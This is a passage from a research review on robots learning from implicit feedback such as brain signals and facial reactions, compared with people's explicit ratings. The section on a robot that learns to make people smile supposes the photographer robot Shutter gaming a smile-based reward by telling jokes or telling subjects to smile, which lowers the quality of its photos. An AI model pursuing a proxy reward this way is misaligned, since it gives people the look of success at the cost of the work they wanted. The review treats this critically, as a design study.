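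Even the scores for the same people may be too high. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows of several seconds, and the machine's performance stayed at one level for long stretches. If neighbouring windows were split between the training and test data, a model could have scored well by recognising which stretch a window came from, without learning what disapproval looks like.

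In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used these recordings to train a simulated robot arm. They paired each recording with the robot movement the person had actually been watching or controlling, which avoids the main problem with Kim's experiments. Adding the decoded signal to the reward made little or no difference, but the arm learned faster when the researchers used the signal to adjust its Q-values, its estimates of the total reward each action will eventually bring.

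When the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, this benefit shrank, so the decoded signal contained useful information. But the decoder had learned to predict how close each movement was to the best one rather than what the person thought of it. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are "not guaranteed to reflect the participant's true judgment".

### Noticing a mistake is not the same as disapproving

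The same limitation applies to the EEG studies. In *Evaluating robotic actions*, Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to silently judge 1,000 short clips of simulated robot surgery. The robot succeeded if it pressed hard enough on the marked tissue to switch off a light. A decoder distinguished success from failure with an AUC of 0.67, but the study collected no ratings to compare with people's brain activity during the experiment.

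| Study | What counted as a mistake | Who gave explicit judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and Cheng | Turning away from the square | Nobody |
| Kim and colleagues, both experiments | The same head turns | Nobody |
| Vukelić and colleagues | Moving against an arrow that showed the best route | Three other people, with key presses |
| Lingelbach and colleagues | Leaving the light on | Nine people in a preliminary test |
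| Santaniello and colleagues, both experiments | Departing from near-optimal behaviour | Nobody, although people rated their own workload |

All these studies compare brain signals with a standard that doesn't depend on the person's opinion, as Cui and colleagues did with faces and known rewards. None compares brain signals with the same person's ratings of the same moments, or tests whether ratings of single actions add up to an overall rating. Faces have had a stricter test in this respect, because Li and colleagues compared them with people's own key presses, and Zhang and colleagues with people's own ratings.

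Two other experiments come closer. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, review one in which people moved a robot arm by hand while the arm used different strategies to avoid awkward positions. People preferred the more predictable strategy, which also produced weaker error-related potentials. This is encouraging, but it only compares strategies overall, so it doesn't show whether the brain signal matched people's opinions from moment to moment. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) describes the other experiment, in which Iwane and colleagues looked for error-related potentials while people evaluated a robot arm by purely subjective criteria. More experiments should use tasks like this, because people can disagree about what counts as a mistake.

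A staged mistake is both unexpected and unwelcome, so we can't tell from it which of the two the brain is responding to. Some of the brain responses that Lingelbach and colleagues discuss also grow stronger when something is merely unusual or uncertain. If the robot photographer suddenly turns its head away, a subject who finds this funny may produce much the same signal as one who finds it rude.

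### Does the brain escape politeness?

Error-related potentials arise without any intention to communicate, so a polite person probably can't hide them as easily as a frown. This gives them an advantage over faces when someone doesn't want to criticise a robot in front of its designer. But nobody in these experiments had a reason to be polite, so the results don't show how large the advantage is. Researchers could test this by having people watch the same mistakes alone and with the designer in the room. If people's faces were less expressive with the designer present but their brain responses stayed the same, the argument for using brain signals would be much stronger.

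The signal also depends on attention. Achanccaray and colleagues describe one experiment in which difficult mental arithmetic weakened people's error-related potentials, and another in which boredom weakened them. Brain signals, like key presses, are therefore harder to use when people are busy with a task of their own.

Detection is unreliable even in the laboratory, where the 13 articles in the review report average accuracies between 54% and 87.2%. Accuracy also varies a lot from person to person. Ehrlich and Cheng's decoders were right more than 75% of the time for four of their 11 participants, but less than 65% of the time for three others, and close to chance for one of those three. A robot that relied on EEG might miss some people's opinions altogether, as a camera does with people whose faces don't move.

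The equipment is another obstacle. Conventional EEG caps need gel under each electrode. Vukelić and colleagues also tested a dry headset, which is quicker to put on, but its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the gel system. They asked people to avoid blinking, moving their eyes and clenching their teeth except during breaks, which would be hard while cooking. The decoder also needs the start time of each action. Ehrlich and Cheng put a light and a sensor on NAO's head to time its turns. Finding those start times would be harder with a robot that moves continuously.

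Decoders don't transfer well between tasks either. When Ehrlich and Cheng calibrated theirs on the cursor and tested them on the robot, the decoders recognised only 34.9% of the wrong head turns. For the same person and task, error-related potentials can stay stable for up to 600 days, so one calibration might last a long time. But calibration takes many examples. In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (2020), each person watched 540 robot actions, 60 of them wrong, before the robot began to learn from them.

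With staged mistakes, the experimenter can label all those examples in advance. When success is a matter of taste, the person has to supply the labels, unless a decoder calibrated on obvious mistakes also works for matters of taste, which none of these experiments tested. The method is meant to avoid explicit feedback, but rating 540 actions on a single dimension would take about 69 minutes at the 7.7 seconds per rating that Zhang and colleagues measured.

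## When do reactions and ratings diverge, and what can a robot do about it?

Suppose a subject grins at Shutter's first joke and, half an hour later, barely moves her mouth at another she finds just as funny. She rates both 6 for entertainment. A reaction model that learned from the first grin would score the second joke too low, and a robot relying on the model would stop telling that joke.

### Do people react less as time goes on?

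The two REACT datasets, from the 72 Space Invaders players and Shutter's 40 subjects, suggest that they do. Facial activity fell between the middle and last pairs of games, which could be because the robot changed strategy. But Candon and colleagues also found a fall within the middle pair, where faces were significantly more active during the first of the robot's six visits than during the last. A change of strategy can't explain this second fall, but surprise might, since the robot had never crossed to the player's side before that first visit.

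For the photographer, the researchers summarised facial activity during each of the 24 actions each person saw and fitted a straight line to these values over the session. The slope was downward and statistically significant whether they used the mean, median, maximum or standard deviation. But they describe the slopes as slight and the correlations as low, so the time someone had spent with the robot explained little of how expressive their face was. The regression also did not account for each person contributing 24 measurements, which can make a weak trend look more certain than it is.

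Within each photo task, by contrast, faces became more active from the first action to the fourth. People may have been warming to the robot or getting ready to smile for the camera. In the second case, a model that counted smiles as approval would overrate whatever the robot did just before the picture.

In the navigation study, Zhang and colleagues compared observers' prediction errors across ten-minute intervals of sessions that lasted up to an hour, and found them "very stable". This is weak evidence that faces stay equally informative over time. Observers who saw only the follower's face predicted competence no better than chance, so their predictions could hardly get worse. The others could rely on the robot's route, which does not become harder to interpret during a session.

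Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, used a longer task without a robot and found that expressions did not become less intense. Their 61 Japanese participants reacted to an average of 274 short videos each. They may have kept reacting because the instructions told them to use their faces expressively, but each video was also new to them. Shutter had only six types of action, so its subjects may have reacted less because the robot repeated itself. If so, the problem will be worst for a household robot that does the same job every day.

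Fading expressions cause errors only if people's opinions don't fade with them. Shutter's subjects may have smiled less at the later jokes because they liked them less. The REACT data could settle this, because they include ratings of every action. Researchers could fit

rating = a + b × smile + c × n + d × smile × n

where n is the number of the action, from 1 to 24. If faces fade while opinions stay the same, a smile of a given size will go with a higher rating late in the session, and c or d will be positive. If faces and opinions fade together, both will be close to zero.

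Candon and colleagues recommend that future models account for the history of an interaction. Such a model could receive the person's earlier reactions along with the current one, and learn that a small smile counts for more from someone who has almost stopped smiling. Dividing the intensity of each smile by the person's recent average would be simpler but riskier, because it would also hide a real loss of interest.

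### The dispute over reading faces

Even a strong expression may not mean what it seems to. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view that people smile when happy, scowl when angry, and have similar telltale expressions for disgust, fear, sadness and surprise. They cite a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected facial movements correlated with measures of the emotion at 0.31, which explains about 10% of the variation. People made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes.

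People also make these faces without feeling the emotion. They scowl when confused or concentrating, for example, and most studies don't report how often this happens. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, preschool children opened a beautifully wrapped present and found something disappointing, like broken sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the adult who gave it to them, but often looked down, slumped their shoulders and said negative things about the present. A robot that tracked only their mouths would have counted the present as a success, while one that also tracked posture and speech might not have.

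Even professional actors vary in the faces they make for the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of the 13 emotion categories in the study, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. People also judged the photographs differently depending on whether they knew the scenario.

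Software can also make mistakes in detecting facial movements. In a 2017 competition that Barrett and colleagues describe, 38 programs learned to detect facial action units from a million images. Tested on everyday images, they were less than 83% accurate, with F1 scores below 0.65. Current programs are probably better, but detection errors can still give a reaction model the wrong facial movements to interpret.

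Even if most of this is true, a reaction model could still work, because it needs only a statistical link between facial movements and ratings in a known situation. It doesn't have to identify an emotion. The 22% figure concerns fixed combinations of movements, such as the scowl, across many situations, but a model trained on Shutter's subjects could use any movement that tends to accompany low ratings of a head turn. Barrett and colleagues think that many weak signs together might identify an emotion, particularly if researchers study one person at a time and record the context. They also suggest having people rate videos of themselves, much as Shutter's subjects did.

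Cowen and colleagues provide some support for this defence. They collected 45,231 webcam reactions to 2,185 videos and viewers' reports of what they felt. A simple model predicted the average report for each video from the average expression, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. But predictions from one person's expression were only modestly accurate. A single response captured 14.5% of the variation in average expression in the United States and 3.1% in Japan. Averages are therefore useful for choosing a joke that most people will like, but much less useful for finding out whether a particular person liked it.

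### New people, cultures and tasks

The defence also depends on the situation staying the same, so a model that works for one group may fail when the person, culture or task changes. When Zhang and colleagues tested the photographer model on new people, it beat the average rating only at predicting proficiency.

Cowen and colleagues found that similar facial movements went with similar feelings in Japan, North America and Europe, but that many of the movements differed in intensity. A model trained in one place might therefore mistake a restrained smile for indifference in another. Rescaling the intensities for each culture could correct some of this, although the study's Japanese sample was small and all participants were told to be expressive. Cui, Stiber and Zhang and their colleagues did not test their reaction models across cultures, so we don't know how much accuracy a robot would lose.

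Culture also affects how people interpret faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. Barrett and colleagues add that Trobriand Islanders, in the South Pacific, see a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, whereas the common view is that it shows fear. Annotators from another culture might therefore mislabel a robot user's reactions, and a model trained on their labels would repeat the mistake. The user's own ratings avoid this problem.

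The evidence is mixed on whether a model of people's reactions transfers to new tasks. EMPATHIC's model transferred from the cartoon bus to a robot arm, at least when its results were averaged over many watchers. But surprise more often meant an error with the coffee robot and a success with the hospital cart. In public places, people may also be reacting to something other than the robot.

### Calibrating the model to one person

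A robot can adjust for differences between people by collecting a few ratings from each user. Suppose that Anna rates a joke 6 when her smile measures 4 out of 5, and another joke 4 when it measures 2. Ben rates the same jokes 6 and 3, with smiles of 1 and 0. Straight lines through these points give

Anna: rating = 2 + 1 × smile

Ben: rating = 3 + 3 × smile

A smile score of 1 predicts a rating of 3 from Anna and 6 from Ben. A model trained on data from both, with no input identifying the person, would be wrong about at least one of them.

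Two ratings are too few to trust, so the robot should start with the typical user's slope and move towards the individual's as ratings come in. A standard method gives the person's own slope a weight of n/(n + k), where n is the number of ratings, and gives the typical slope the rest. The constant k is large when ratings are noisy and small when people differ a lot. With k = 12 and four ratings from Ben, his own slope of 3 gets a weight of 0.25. If the typical slope is 1.2, the robot uses 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1.65. If a person's face never moves, no slope will help, and the robot has to learn in some other way.

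There is little direct evidence that calibrating a model to each person helps. A little training data from each new person made Stiber's error detector faster and somewhat improved the decoders of blood flow in the brain. But both experiments calibrated the model against the machine's performance, not the person's opinion. The obvious next test is to give the photographer model each subject's ratings of the first photo and see whether it better predicts their ratings of the other five.

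### A robot that learns to make people smile

A learning robot can also drive reactions and ratings apart by itself. Suppose that Shutter receives a reward equal to the intensity of the subject's smile and can choose between two actions, with these invented values:

| Action | Smile (0–5) | Proficiency rating (1–7) | Entertainment rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring the face | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
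| Telling a joke | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the robot takes four actions before each photo, telling four jokes earns a total reward of 12 from people's reactions, while centring the face four times earns 2. The robot will learn to tell jokes, and its photos may show the subject laughing but at the edge of the frame. The problem is visible in the proficiency ratings, which total 12 for the jokes and 24 for the centring.

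Ratings show the difference between centring the face and telling the joke only if the researchers keep proficiency and entertainment separate. The average of the two ratings is 4.5 for both actions, so a robot that learned from the average would have no reason to prefer either. With separate ratings, the designer can weight each one according to the robot's purpose. If proficiency counts for 80% and entertainment for 20%, centring the face scores 5.4 and the joke scores 3.6.

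Shutter can also get smiles more easily by telling the subject to smile. People will probably do so whatever they think of the robot, because they are having their picture taken.

Testing the reaction model beforehand may not show whether it will stay accurate once the robot starts learning from it. Shutter chose its actions at random, so a model trained on its subjects' reactions would learn from a mixture of jokes, head turns and instructions. Smiles might predict good ratings fairly well across that mixture. Once the robot starts choosing actions to get smiles, it will favour those that produce more smiling than the ratings justify, and the model's accuracy on the old mixture will not be a reliable measure of its accuracy on the new one. The robot should therefore keep collecting some ratings while it learns. If the model predicts a rating of 6 for the jokes and people keep rating them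 3, the robot should stop using the model.

For the robot photographer, Shutter, this has been argued but not observed, because Shutter learned nothing from its subjects' faces during the experiment and so could not have learned to pursue smiles. The bus in Robotaxi did learn from faces, but it could only choose which objects to head for. A direct test would be to have Shutter learn from smiles with one group and from proficiency ratings with another, then compare the photographs.

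Ratings can also reflect how pleasant an agent is more than how well it performs. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) summarises a video game study in which how helpful people judged a computer-controlled agent to be had more to do with how annoying they found it than with how many points it scored for them. A robot that learned from a single rating of helpfulness might become more pleasant without becoming more useful, so designers should also measure the result of the task.

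### Learning from actions and buttons together

When one source of feedback is unreliable, a robot can combine it with another. Candon's dissertation describes PIE (Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback), the method behind her pizza-making robot. PIE doesn't use facial expressions, but the same mathematics could include them.

PIE assumes that the value of an action a in a situation s has two parts:

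R(s, a) = R_goal(s, a) + λ w · φ(s, a)

The first part is progress towards the pizza, which the robot already knows how to measure. In the second, φ describes features that the person might care about, such as whether the cheese goes on before the sauce. The weights w are how much the person cares about each feature, and λ sets the importance of preferences relative to the goal. The robot has to learn w, and it can do so from the person's own actions because it assumes that the same weights apply to both partners. For example, it assumes that someone who likes to add the cheese first also wants the robot to pass it first.

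Each piece of feedback divides the possible actions into accepted and rejected ones. When the person adds the cheese, PIE counts that action as accepted and everything else the person could have done as rejected. A press of the "good" button accepts what the robot just did and rejects its alternatives, and a press of "bad" does the reverse. The probability of the feedback, given the weights, is

P(feedback | w) = Σ exp(β R(s, a)) over accepted actions / Σ exp(β R(s, a)) over all possible actions

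β measures how consistently the person follows their preferences. At β = 0 their choices are random, and at a high β they almost always choose the best action. PIE adjusts the weights to maximize the product of the probabilities of all the feedback so far. It does this from many starting points and averages the results.

Suppose cheese, sauce and olives are equally useful for the pizza, the preferred first ingredient is worth 1 extra point, and β is 1. The person adds the cheese. Later, the robot passes the sauce first, and the person presses "bad".

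| Feedback | Probability if they prefer cheese first | Probability if they prefer sauce first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the cheese | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.7 |
| Presses "bad" for the sauce | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.09 | 5.1 |

If the two preferences were equally likely at first, the first now has a probability of about 83%. The button press is weaker evidence than the action because it rules out only one of three ingredients. These results depend heavily on β. At β = 10, adding the cheese would favour the first preference by about 22,000 to 1, so a single slip by a distracted cook would badly mislead the robot.

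Candon tried three values of β in the simulated collaborations, which lasted ten pizzas each. Combining the two sources worked best when β was 1 or 10, with errors of 0.08 and 0.09. The largest error, 0.44, came from buttons alone when the robot assumed a β of 0.1. The simulated person pressed the correct button at every step, but the robot treated the presses as almost random. In a second experiment, errors rose significantly when the robot misjudged how consistently the person acted.

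The 21 real participants each picked a preference from a list and made three pizzas with a robot arm, while Shutter spoke to them and occasionally reminded them to give feedback. Candon ran the learning afterwards on the recorded data, so the robot did not adapt to anyone during the session. PIE was much less accurate with real people than in simulation, perhaps partly because real people could ignore the buttons, which the simulated person never did. Candon set β for each participant from a practice pizza, but did not test whether this helped.

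PIE has no rule for conflicting feedback, and Candon lists how to handle it among the open questions. One answer would be to give each source its own β, with a low value for faces. With β = 0.2, a pleased expression when the robot passes the sauce favours "sauce first" by 1.2 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 for a press of "good" at β = 1. Five such expressions would carry as much weight as one press, provided that they were independent and not all due to the same good mood. The robot could then still learn from faces when it had no better feedback.

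### When should the robot ask?

A robot could also use people's reactions to decide when to ask for explicit feedback. In *Towards Better Robot Learners*, Candon imagines someone who wants pepperoni under the cheese and whose robot hands over the cheese too early. The person rolls their eyes, but the mistake seems too small for the "bad job" button. The robot could respond to the eye-roll by asking a question. Candon suggests this for future research and reports no experiment on it.

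A simple rule would be to ask when the likely cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of interrupting:

ask if min(p, 1 − p) × L > c

Here p is the reaction model's estimate of the probability that the person approves, L is the penalty for guessing wrong, and c is the penalty for asking. If the penalty is 10 points for a wrong guess and 2 for a question, the robot asks whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8. At p = 0.9, the expected penalty for guessing is only 1 point, so the robot doesn't ask.

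The rule works only if the model's confidence is justified. If the model estimates a 95% chance of approval from a polite smile, the robot won't ask or find out that the estimate was wrong. It should also ask at random occasionally, to measure how often confident predictions are wrong. It would also be worth asking when the person's face and the context suggest very different ratings, for instance when a subject laughs at a head turn that most people rate 2 for proficiency.

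Stiber tested a similar idea with a bench-building robot, but the robot asked when a reaction suggested an error, not when its model was unsure. In Candon's experiments, people gave feedback sooner and more often when the robot reminded them just before it changed its behaviour, which offers some guidance on timing.

### Steering a real robot by predicted competence

A robot can act on predicted ratings without asking anyone for a rating. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* describes a wheeled service robot that did this in the corridors around a laboratory. The robot used a simplified version of Diehl and colleagues' causal model that left out the follower's distance from the robot, so the model received no information about people's reactions.

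The robot's ordinary navigation software drove by default. The causal model predicted how competent the next eight seconds of motion would look if the robot kept its current speed and rate of turn. When the estimated probability of seeming competent fell below 50%, the system searched for the smallest change that would raise it enough, applied the new speed and direction for one second, and checked again. The researchers ran ten routes of each type, with and without the model. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary software and the second is for the robot with the causal model:

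| | Straight | Corner | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted competence | 93% / 81% | 25% / 65% | 74% / 88% |
| Time spent getting closer to the goal | 99% / 99% | 72% / 94% | 87% / 98% |
| Time standing still | 1% / 6% | 47% / 11% | 12% / 8% |
| Path efficiency (1 is a straight line) | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.97 |

The model helped on all four measures when there were obstacles. At corners, the robot hesitated much less but took a less direct path. The paper also lists reduced unnecessary turning as an improvement there, but its figures show an increase from 0 to 0.14. On straight routes, where the ordinary software was already nearly perfect, the model mostly slowed the robot down.

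The gains in predicted competence are the least convincing part of the table, because the same model steered the robot and scored it. Time spent moving and path efficiency are better evidence, since they don't depend on the model's predictions. The researchers also labelled 57 stretches of earlier driving as competent or not, and at the 50% threshold the model's predictions closely matched their labels (a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers were judging their own robot, and nobody who met it in the corridor rated it.

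In some runs, the model steered the robot close to or towards a wall, as it had in one of Diehl and colleagues' scenarios. The researchers propose switching the model off when there is too little free space. Ratings from passers-by would also help, because someone who sees a robot heading for a wall is unlikely to rate it as competent, even when the model's confidence is high.
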